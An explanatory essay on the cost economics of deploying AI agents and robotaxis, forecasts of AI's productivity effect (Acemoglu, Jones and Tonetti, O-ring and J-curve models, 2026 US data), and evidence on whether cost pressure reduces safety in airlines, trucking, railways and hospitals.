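A robotaxi company has to buy a car before it sells a ride, and in the earlier example it needed 12 paid trips a day to recover the cost of the car. A company that tries an agent on one task has no such minimum. If the result is bad, it can stop after losing the $28 it paid for the attempt. An idle agent also costs nothing overnight. Agent running time per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold, while Waymo's fleet grew by 16 percent between spring and autumn 2026.

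A robotaxi that loses money on a quiet day can make money on a busy one because its fixed costs are spread over more rides, but an AI agent's costs are nearly all variable. If each accepted task costs more than a person would charge, doing more of them only increases the loss. Fixing this requires a higher acceptance rate, faster review or cheaper mistakes.

The largest advantage of office work is that people can usually look at the result before it does any harm. Where they can't, or where the look costs as much as the job, the work starts to resemble driving:

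| Task | Can a person check it before it takes effect? | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Yes | Some of the reviewer's time |
| Rewriting a well-tested program | Yes, and tests do much of the checking | Another attempt |
| Watching a training run | A false alarm, yes; a missed one, no | Wasted computing |
| Answering a customer's call | No | Sometimes the customer |
| Renewing a prescription | Yes, for much of the price of a renewal | Sometimes a patient's health |
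| Paying an invoice or changing a live system | Only if the agent has to wait for approval | Lost money or an outage |

Tasks within the same job can differ in whether a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. An agent that drafts a refund letter works under review, while one that sends the refund does not. Companies can therefore automate the drafting first and leave a person to send the refund.

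AI agents doing the tasks near the bottom of the table also share a problem with robotaxis, because identical copies can make the same mistake. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so an update that makes it misread one kind of invoice affects all of them on the same day. A reviewer who sees ten misread invoices a week may think each is an isolated mistake.

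## What does this imply for forecasts of AI's economic effect?

Forecasts that count everything AI can do overstate its effect, because companies use AI only for work that it does more cheaply even after paying for checks, mistakes and equipment. Nobody knows what share of work that is, and forecasts depend heavily on it. Changing one assumption about cost nearly triples a well-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity, and American data for 2026 fit both slow and fast forecasts.

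### A forecast made of three percentages

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66 percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, bases the method on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a task accounts for 1 percent of GDP and its cost falls by a tenth, the economy gains about 0.1 percent. The total gain is the share of the economy where companies use AI, multiplied by the average saving there:

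20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

The 20 percent is the share of work, weighted by pay, that is "exposed" to AI, meaning AI could do it or speed it up. The 23 percent is the share of that work that companies would find worth automating within ten years. The 14.4 percent is the average saving in total cost. Acemoglu derived it from two experiments, one on writing and one in a call centre, in which early AI assistants cut labour costs by 27 percent on average. The saving in total cost is smaller because labour makes up only a little over half the cost of the tasks.

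Only the 23 percent reflects the cost of putting AI to work, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Share worth automating | Average saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14.4% | 0.3% |
| 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 60% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 28.8% | 3.5% |

The last row also doubles the saving, to roughly what an office agent would achieve by doing a $100 task for $45. That is the agent's cost in the earlier example when reviewers accept 79 percent of its work and missed errors are cheap.

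The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed Acemoglu's inputs the same year and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1. All these figures describe the tools of 2023, so they are now mainly useful for seeing which assumptions matter. Acemoglu had reason to expect an even smaller gain, because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, summarises his argument that AI will be harder to apply where the work is complex and depends on context.

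The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula leaves out the most important channels, above all research. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields come to rely on computing to make discoveries. This is a fair objection to an estimate of AI's whole effect, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong for the tasks it covers.

### Where the 23 percent came from

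Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people who knew each task how accurate a system would have to be to replace a worker. They then estimated what it would cost to build and run such a system, and compared that with the wages a company pays for the task. Wages for visual tasks are often small. If five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients, the bakery pays $14,400 a year for that task, far less than a custom camera system would cost.

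At the prices of the time, automation made economic sense for tasks that accounted for 23 percent of the wages paid for vision work. *Rethinking AI's impact*, MIT CSAIL's own summary, restates this as about a quarter of the jobs where vision is important. The two claims differ because a company may automate one task in a job and still employ the person who does the others.

The 23 percent estimate applies to a bakery that builds its own system, but most companies rent a language model that thousands of others also use. If a vision system cost a hypothetical $100,000 to build, the bakery would need seven years of savings to recover that, even if the system cost nothing to run. Split among 1,000 bakeries, the building cost would be $100 each. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would speed up if AI were sold as a service or if costs fell rapidly. Some of the same researchers describe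 two phases of automation in Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*. Companies first automate the tasks where it already pays, and then progress slows until costs fall a lot or somebody finds a new business model.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, examined 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 people who knew the tasks. In its model, a company chooses how accurate its system should be, not only whether to buy one. Better accuracy needs more data and computing, with diminishing returns. Because of this long-tail problem, going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. For many tasks, the cheapest choice is a system that does part of the work and leaves the rest to people.

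Li and colleagues find that about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating when each company deploys its own system. The share rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy, and companies that adopt it automate most of the task. A forecaster could therefore use this study to justify a share below Acemoglu's 23 percent or one well above it. The case for a higher share is stronger for office software, which vendors already sell to everybody. But although a vendor can spread the cost of building a system across its customers, each customer still has to check the output.

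### Why the slowest tasks set the limit

Hulten's theorem works for small changes. If AI transforms most of the economy, the work it does not improve begins to hold back everything else. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes 80 of those hours ten times as productive. They shrink to 8 hours, the other 20 stay as they were, and the product now takes 28 hours. The same people can make 100 ÷ 28, or about 3.6 times as much. In general, if AI makes a share a of the work k times as productive, output rises by a factor of

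1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ k).

Even if k were infinite, the 20 hours would remain, and output could never rise more than fivefold.

Cost affects both a and k. The share a is the portion of work companies hand over to AI, which can be much less than what AI could do. If AI could handle 95 of the 100 hours at the same tenfold speed, output would rise to 6.9 times its original level, but if only 80 are worth handing over, it would rise to 3.6 times. The speed k depends as much on the time spent checking the AI's work as on the AI itself. An agent that works instantly but needs six minutes of review for every hour of work it replaces speeds up that work tenfold.

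The calculation assumes that people whose work shrinks can move to the work that remains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, consider the harsher case in which they stay put. If a set of tasks with a share s of GDP becomes infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily an economy can make up for too little of one task by doing more of another. When σ is zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

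Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy just 2 percent richer. Work that people could do remotely at a computer makes up perhaps a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, the gain would depend heavily on σ. Output would rise by about 18 percent with σ at 0.3, rise by 50 percent with σ at 0.5, and more than triple with σ at 0.75.

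The history of computing is a reason to take weak links seriously. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Stanford growth economist Charles Jones as pointing out that a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its users are clearly not 100 million times more productive. As computing became cheaper, each use cost less, and people's judgement about what to compute became the scarce part.

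### What happens when one mistake spoils the result

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a stricter kind of dependence in his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. Ten tasks, each done at 99 percent of the ideal quality, give a product worth about 90 percent of the ideal. If nine are perfect and one is done at 50 percent, the product loses half its value. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows only most of a recipe.

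*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this theory. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. In an invented job of four tasks, suppose the quality of each task equals the hours a worker gives it in an eight-hour day, and output is the product of the four qualities. Two hours on each task gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does one task with quality m, the worker can give 2.67 hours to each of the other three, and output is about 19 × m. The machine is therefore worth using if its quality is above 0.84, less than half the worker's 2 on the same task.

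Each further task is harder to automate because the worker is by then concentrating on fewer tasks. In a four-task job, the machine needs a quality of 1.2 to take over the second task, 2 for the third and 8 for the last, which is almost ten times the quality needed for the first. Counting each task as a quarter of the job would leave this difference out of a forecast. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, the usual exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace. Workers' income can even rise, because their remaining tasks become more valuable.

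Jones uses this reasoning in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a talk that compares radiologists with Uber drivers. Radiologists do much more than read scans, and they are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. A driver's job includes fewer other tasks, so automating the driving can lower wages. Robotaxis still require some human work, such as cleaning and moving stuck cars, but people other than the drivers do it, and it takes far less time per ride than driving.

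Because tasks depend on one another, gradual improvement in AI can also produce little visible gain for a while and then a lot. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, describes AI carrying out consecutive steps without handing the work back to a person. Suppose AI can do steps 1 to 4 and 6 to 9 of a job, but a person has to do step 5. The person must take the work over and then pass it back. If a better model can do step 5, the company saves the person's time on that step and on both handovers.

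### How fast does growth rise if the weak links go?

Jones and Tonetti built these ideas into a model of the American economy in which automation produces new ideas, which in turn lead to more automation. They found that if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since then, even with better machines for the tasks already automated. If this is right, growth depends heavily on the cost of extending AI to each new kind of task.

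Their simulations give two very different paths. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's May version of the simulations raised the growth figure for 2040 to 13 percent.

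These numbers depend partly on ChatGPT's answers about which of a list of tasks companies had automated in each period. When Jones and Tonetti halved the resulting automation rate, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers fell from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The fast path starts at 4.2 percent growth in 2020, about twice the economy's usual rate, so the economy has not followed that path so far, though it could join it later.

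Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, on the view that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows for. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the general gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth.

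### Electric motors and the dip before the gain

Even when a technology is cheap enough to buy, the gains may take decades to appear. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case, the electrification of American factories, in 1990. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power by 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920. At first, factory owners replaced one steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners build single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work.

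David also explained that owners were slow to rebuild because their old factories still worked, and it made little sense to scrap a sound building to save on power. How quickly the cheaper technology spread therefore depended partly on how quickly old equipment wore out.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in 2021 how such a change can make productivity look worse at first and better later, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve. Companies that adopt a new technology spend staff time on training, new software and new ways of working, and national accounts mostly don't count what that time produces. If a company with 100 staff and $10 million of sales moves five people to redesigning its work around AI, its sales may drop to $9.5 million while its payroll stays the same. If the redesign later lifts sales to $11 million, measured productivity jumps, partly because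 of the earlier investment that nobody recorded. After correcting for hidden investment linked to computers and software, the researchers estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 percent above the official level.

The J-curve makes forecasts harder to test, because weak productivity figures can mean either that AI isn't paying off or that companies are still investing in it. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should look for evidence of that investment, such as the staff hours companies spend redesigning work. Those hours are also a cost per user that a cheaper model does not reduce.

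### Is AI a normal technology?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change, so they expect AI's economic effect to unfold over decades. Their evidence includes a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which missed two thirds of cases when researchers tested it. They also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of all work hours.

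That survey predates agents that can work alone for hours. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for a total of almost six working days per researcher each day, although OpenAI is far from a typical employer. The hospital tool is stronger evidence than the survey, because even with better models, a product still has to be tested where people will use it. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, which shows the same problem in a far more capable system.

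People who expect faster diffusion argue that AI can reduce its own deployment costs. An agent can write the software that connects it to a company's systems, write tests for its own work and draft instructions for staff. The best evidence is that OpenAI's estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Waymo has also cut the time it takes to open its service to everyone in a new city, from months to weeks. But AI checks on AI work catch fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes, and an agent cannot accept legal liability for what it does.

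The argument about research is more powerful if it holds, because AI that improves AI would raise capability and cut costs at once, without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise. In *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, the share of tasks that AI can perform rises steadily with computing power until AI can do all of them. Capability is therefore the main limit, and the model leaves little room for tasks that AI can do but that cost too much to check. Yet research has weak links too, such as experiments that take months and judgement about which questions to ask. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI also speeds up the production of ideas, but growth still accelerates slowly. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that the share of tasks left to people always shrinks slowly in the long run, but that growth can still become explosive.

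Another reason to expect faster diffusion is that customers need little new hardware for office work. An accountant already has a computer, while each robotaxi service has to buy its cars. But the companies that run the models have to buy many chips. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after years of dependable declines. In the $71 office task example, running the agent cost less than $7, so passing on the whole increase would add less than a dollar. The increase would matter more for agents that cost $50 an hour to run.

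Forecasts of a rapid economic effect are most plausible for office tasks whose results are easy to check, and least plausible where mistakes injure people or where staff must reorganise their work first. Most jobs include both kinds of work, so a single date for AI's economic effect is likely to mislead.

### What the 2026 figures can settle

AI investment is already large enough to show up in national accounts. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Business investment rose at a 12.7 percent rate, and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4 percent. Consumer spending also grew, at 3.8 percent.

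Estimates of how much of this growth comes from AI differ because they count different things. A report covered in PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put AI's share at about one third. But many of the chips and computers are imported, and national accounts subtract imports from GDP. If a company buys a $100 server and $90 of it is imported, investment rises by $100 but GDP by only $10. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculated that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. That calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States.

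Some AI investment may also replace other investment. Baker writes that spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, partly because builders cannot find enough workers. Home building fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, which *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) links to demand for data centres.

All of that measures what companies spend on AI. A forecast of AI's economic effect is about what they get back, which should appear in productivity. American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the increase over the full year as 2.1 percent, so the previous three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6 percent.

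Productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. Adding Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 percentage points would give 2.2 percent, close to the latest year's 2.1 percent. Acemoglu's estimate would add less than 0.1 points, too little to detect, but many other causes could have produced the rest of the increase. The latest figure is also close to the average since the Second World War, so one year of data can't show which forecast is right. That figure does count against the view that AI has already transformed the economy.

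In the third quarter, output per hour rose about as fast as GDP, so total hours worked must have barely grown. AI doing more of the work could explain this, but so could a shrinking supply of immigrant workers. The fall in call-centre employment that Revelio Labs found points more specifically to AI, because other office jobs in the same middle-income countries kept growing.

Productivity growth of 3 percent or more for several years would support the fast view, especially in industries that use AI but don't make it. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter. The slow view would be more plausible if AI investment stayed high through the end of the decade and productivity growth fell back towards 1.5 percent.

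### What to estimate besides capability

Instead of borrowing a figure like 23 percent, a forecaster could build one from costs, starting with the number of AI tasks or vehicles that one person can supervise. Suppose companies hand over 80 of every 100 hours of work, the other 20 stay with people, and supervision is the only labour left in the automated part. The gain in output is then:

| Supervision ratio | Output compared with before |
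|---|---|
| 1 person to 3 | 2.1 times |
| 1 person to 10 | 3.6 times |
| 1 person to 43 | 4.6 times |
| No supervision | 5 times |

China's guidelines for driverless taxis set a minimum of one remote worker for every three vehicles, while Waymo has roughly one for every 43. Going from three to ten tasks per person adds as much to output as all later improvement combined, so forecasters benefit more from knowing whether a job will allow ten tasks per person than whether it will ever allow a hundred.

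Whether a task is worth giving to an AI agent depends on how much each error costs. In the earlier office example, an accepted result from the agent cost $61 before counting missed errors, compared with $100 for a person. If 2 percent of accepted results contain a missed error, and the person would make none, the agent is cheaper as long as an error costs less than about $1,950. Raising the acceptance rate from 46 to 79 percent lifts that limit to about $3,200. Halving the rate of missed errors to 1 percent instead lifts it to about $3,900. A forecast should therefore estimate how much of the wage bill lies in tasks whose errors cost less than the limit and how quickly the rate of missed errors is falling, neither of which can be learned from benchmarks that report only average accuracy.

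Hardware life affects how quickly companies adopt new machines, as well as depreciation. If machines last 15 years and owners wait until they wear out, they replace only one in 15 each year, however good the new ones are. AI agents for office work don't replace machines, so they mostly avoid this delay.

Time to approval delays everything after it, as it has for Waymo in London. If approval takes T years and the old equipment lasts H years, the share that has changed over after ten years is roughly

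(10 − T) ÷ H,

up to a maximum of 100 percent. With four years to approval and equipment that lasts 15 years, it is 40 percent.

Suppose Acemoglu was far too cautious and 60 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating. If all of those tasks needed approval and new equipment on that schedule, only 40 percent of them would be automated within ten years, and the productivity gain would be 0.69 percent, almost exactly the original estimate. If they were all office tasks that needed neither, the gain would be 1.7 percent.

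## Why might cost pressure reduce safety, and has it done so in other industries?

Cost pressure is most likely to reduce safety when a company would not pay the full cost of an accident, or when its staff cannot tell how close they are to one. Studies of airlines, trucking companies and hospitals mostly find more accidents where money is tighter, though the effect is often modest. Yet crash rates halved in three American transport industries after the government let companies compete on price, probably in part because the government also inspected them more.

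### How much would a company spend on safety?

A company that wants to keep its total costs down spends on safety until the next dollar saves less than a dollar of expected loss. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident at a plant is 0.01 × e^(−s), where s is the company's safety spending in millions of dollars a year. Spending nothing leaves a 1 percent chance, and each extra million cuts the chance by 63 percent. If an accident would cost the company L million dollars, its expected cost is

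s + 0.01 × e^(−s) × L,

which is lowest when s = ln(L ÷ 100).

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm. A company that would bear the full loss spends $2.3 million a year on safety, and the chance of an accident is 0.1 percent. If the company owns only $200 million, bankruptcy caps its loss at that amount, so it spends $0.7 million a year and the chance rises to 0.5 percent. The company saves $1.6 million a year, but total expected harm rises by $4 million.

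*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the general case of a party that cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Below some level of assets, the party takes no care, and above that level it takes more care the more it owns. In the example, the level is $100 million. The cap also affects whether the company builds the plant. Safety spending and expected liability together cost the company $1.7 million a year, so it would build a plant that earns $3 million a year before those costs, even though the plant costs $5.7 million a year when the harm the company would never pay for is included.

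These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't at fault. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care, and Shavell showed that this reduces the problem. If courts set the standard at $2.3 million of safety spending, a company that meets it owes no damages. A company with $400 million in assets would pay $2.4 million in safety spending and expected damages if it ignored the standard, so complying is cheaper. A company with $200 million in assets would pay only $1.7 million, so it would still ignore the standard.

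Owners can also reduce what they stand to lose by taking out secured loans. *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006) models an entrepreneur who finances a risky business this way. If the business fails, the lender is repaid before accident victims. The entrepreneur borrows more through secured loans than is good for society, and then has less reason to be careful. If the $200 million company owed $100 million in secured loans, its owners would have only $100 million at stake and would spend nothing on safety.

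A shortage of cash can also lead a company to spend too little on safety, even if it would have to pay in full for an accident. If it has only $1 million to spend on safety, the chance of an accident is 0.37 percent, and one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by $3.68. The company should borrow that dollar, but banks may not lend to a business in trouble. Savage (2003) adds in *Deregulation and Safety* that companies pay for training and equipment immediately, while the benefit is fewer crashes over many years. A new company may know exactly what training costs but have little idea what a crash would cost.

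### How careful people drift towards an accident

The calculation assumes that somebody in the company knows how much each saving adds to the risk. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought this was rarely true. His 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described working practices as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than people can bear, and an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both tend to move the work towards an accident. Practices vary a little from day to day, and people keep the variations that save money or effort.

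Extra layers of protection can hide this drift. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards and each fails one time in a hundred, so that all three fail together one time in a million. If the staff stop using one of them, the other two fail together one time in ten thousand. The risk has risen a hundredfold, but nothing bad happens 9,999 times out of 10,000, so the shortcut looks like a sensible way to save money.

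Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to choices by people in different departments and companies, including carrying too many passengers, overloading trucks, pushing to save time, and transferring the ferry to a port where the crew had to dock differently. Each choice made sense to the person making it, who could not see the others. Rasmussen concluded that if the final mistake in such a case were prevented, another mistake would set off the accident.

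He also doubted the usual remedies. People tend to use up a wider safety margin, and a safety campaign works only while somebody keeps it going. He preferred to show people where the limit was and let them practise working near it, which he thought could be both safer and more efficient than a large margin that shrinks without anyone noticing.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process at NASA, which she called the normalisation of deviance. NASA kept flying the space shuttle although engineers knew that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. They had seen this damage, which the design was not supposed to allow, as early as the second flight in 1981. They analysed it and decided that the joint still had enough safety margin, and NASA flew again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal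 and slightly worse damage easier to accept.

The space shuttle *Challenger*, whose loss gave Kremer's O-ring theory its name, broke up on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven crew. The 24 flights before it were much weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. By the rule of three, which also gives the number of miles a car company must drive without a failure, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about one in eight, at 95% confidence.

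Vaughan's account differs from the economic one because she found that schedules and budgets had shaped what people at NASA regarded as normal, not that managers had knowingly traded lives for money. A larger fine would do little to change the behaviour of people who believe they are within the limits. However, Vaughan and Rasmussen both worked backwards from disasters, so their cases leave out organisations that drifted just as far without an accident. The cases therefore cannot show how often drift leads to harm.

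### Do airlines have more accidents when profits fall?

The effect is easier to measure in airlines, because US carriers must disclose their finances and investigators record every accident. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. It related each airline's accidents per departure to its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin kept the cost of an accident from lowering the profit figure used to explain it. The study also controlled for the year, flight length, the airline's experience, and flying abroad or in Alaska.

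In Rose's study of airlines, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 15 percent fewer accidents to about 1 percent more. But the effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, which counts against the explanation that good managers at some airlines produce both profits and safety.

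Accident rates in the sample were falling by about 7 percent a year for reasons unrelated to profit, so a fairly large drop in margin set an airline back by about a year of normal progress. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a survey of the research, reports a larger effect on fatal accidents, at more than 15 percent for a 5-point change in margin, but fatal accidents are so rare that this estimate is less precise.

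Smaller airlines seem to account for most of the effect, with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents for the same 7.6 points. Rose found no clear effect among the largest. Her data include too few accidents to prove that the groups differ, but her data on incidents (dangerous events that stop short of an accident) do show a difference. She suggested that large airlines can raise money more easily, or that regulators watch them more closely.

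Peter Madsen, a management researcher, reached a different result in 2013. According to his university, BYU, he studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, and found the risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target. For every 10 percent that its results were above or below the target, an accident was 7 percent less likely. He found the same pattern in 5,829 lesser incidents. Madsen thought people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. He did not think managers deliberately cut safety to meet a target.

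If Madsen is right, the result of a study that looks for a straight-line relationship between profits and accidents will depend on its sample. Higher profits will go with fewer accidents if most of the airlines are above their targets, and with more accidents if most are below. That could explain why earlier studies disagreed. For example, a test in *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* that used only profits and accidents found no sign that profitability causes accidents.

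It is less obvious why an airline far below its target should be safer. Henrich Greve of the business school INSEAD offers a partial answer in *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious highly profitable ones*. When profits fall, top managers become more cautious about which aircraft they buy, because they know what a crash would do to the company. Less senior staff may still save money in ways that harm safety, because they know less about the consequences and are not responsible for the company's survival.

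### Truck drivers' pay and hospital finances

In trucking, cost pressure often leads to low pay for drivers. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* cites a survey in which the median long-haul driver earned $50,000 in 2012 dollars and worked 62 hours a week, which is about $15.50 an hour over a full year. Many drivers are paid by the mile, so they earn nothing while waiting at a loading dock and have a reason to drive longer or faster to make up for it.

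In February 1997, one trucking company raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39.1 percent. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, found that drivers who worked there both before and after the rise had fewer crashes afterwards, even allowing for their growing experience. Because the comparison follows the same people, the drop can't be explained by higher pay attracting better drivers. But the study covers only one company, and other things there may have changed at the same time.

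Comparisons across companies give less consistent results. *Compensation and crash incidence* reports that better benefits for new drivers were associated with fewer crashes, but higher pay per mile was associated with more crashes at some companies and fewer at others, depending on what they already paid. A higher rate per mile also gives drivers more reason to drive extra miles. The question remains unsettled. Congress asked for a study of it, and the National Academies' *Report offers strategies for understanding the impacts of compensation and working conditions* (2024) recommends that the Department of Transportation make better use of its data.

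Using Florida patient records from 1996 to 2000, the economists William Encinosa and Didem Bernard reported in 2005 that patients were more likely to suffer avoidable harm, such as complications after surgery, when a hospital's profit margin had shrunk. In 2023, Sneha Kannan, Joseph Dov Bruch and Zirui Song compared 51 American hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar ones. Harm acquired in hospital, including falls and infections, rose by about 25 percent more at the hospitals that were bought. Private equity firms usually borrow heavily and cut staff, but they also change much else, so cost pressure may not explain all of the rise.

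### Why did transport get safer after deregulation?

Until the late 1970s, the US government controlled fares, freight rates and entry for airlines, railways and trucking companies. Savage found that crash rates in all three industries had fallen by half by 2003, although many people had expected price competition to reduce safety once the government lifted these controls.

According to Rose's survey, airline accidents per million departures fell 54 percent between the ten years before deregulation in 1978 and the ten years after, roughly in line with the long-run trend. In one study the survey covers, accidents that began with equipment failure fell 71 percent, more than accidents overall, which makes widespread neglect of maintenance unlikely. In another, airlines left their engines longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. So some of the maintenance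 savings came from efficiency, and cutting safety spending does not always reduce safety.

From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying was about one in 870,000 flights on the new jet airlines and one in 11.8 million on the established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, one each, and most studies of all accidents, fatal or not, found the new airlines no worse than the established ones. Cheap fares also drew people out of their cars, which are far more dangerous than planes. Savage cites an estimate that this avoided 200 to 300 road deaths a year. Freight, however, shifted from rail to trucks, which may have caused between 30 and 230 deaths a year.

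The railways' experience supports the view that thin margins are dangerous. Price controls had kept the railways poor, and in the 1960s they began underinvesting in track while running heavier wagons over it. Accidents caused by bad track rose by two thirds between 1975 and 1978, then fell to about a quarter of that peak. Deregulation relieved the financial pressure by letting the railways set their own prices and close unprofitable lines.

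The railways credited their better finances for the improvement, while the safety regulator credited its inspectors. The timing suggests that inspection mattered, at least at the start. Track inspections rose sharply after 1978, just as accidents began to fall, but investment did not rise much until 1982. After that, inspections and investment rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. Part of the fall in accidents also came from less shunting in yards, where most collisions and derailments happen.

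Deregulation of trucking brought in many small companies with poor safety records. Congress passed three safety laws between 1982 and 1986, which tightened vehicle standards, set up a national licence and paid for roadside checks. Fatal crashes per mile then fell faster for large trucks than for vehicles in general. In *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, Bier, Joosten and colleagues (2001) examined American aviation and rail and British nuclear power. They similarly judged that deregulation could coexist with a reasonable safety record, but found harm in all three industries, notably from financial pressure, mergers, downsizing and greater use of contractors.

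### When does cost pressure favour safety?

A company that will pay in full for its accidents has no reason to cut a safety budget that is already at the right level. In the example, taking $1 million from the $2.3 million budget raises the expected loss by $1.7 million. Cost pressure then encourages the company to look for cheaper ways to be just as safe. The conclusion changes if victims often fail to trace the harm to the company, as can happen with a pollutant that causes illness years later. If they trace it only half the time, the company in effect faces half the loss:

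| Company's situation | Safety spending | Yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $1,000 million, always traced | $2.3 million | 0.1% |
| Pays $1,000 million, traced half the time | $1.6 million | 0.2% |
| Pays $1,000 million, but has only $1 million in cash for safety | $1.0 million | 0.37% |
| Goes bankrupt at $200 million | $0.7 million | 0.5% |
| Pays $1,000 million, traced one time in ten | nothing | 1% |

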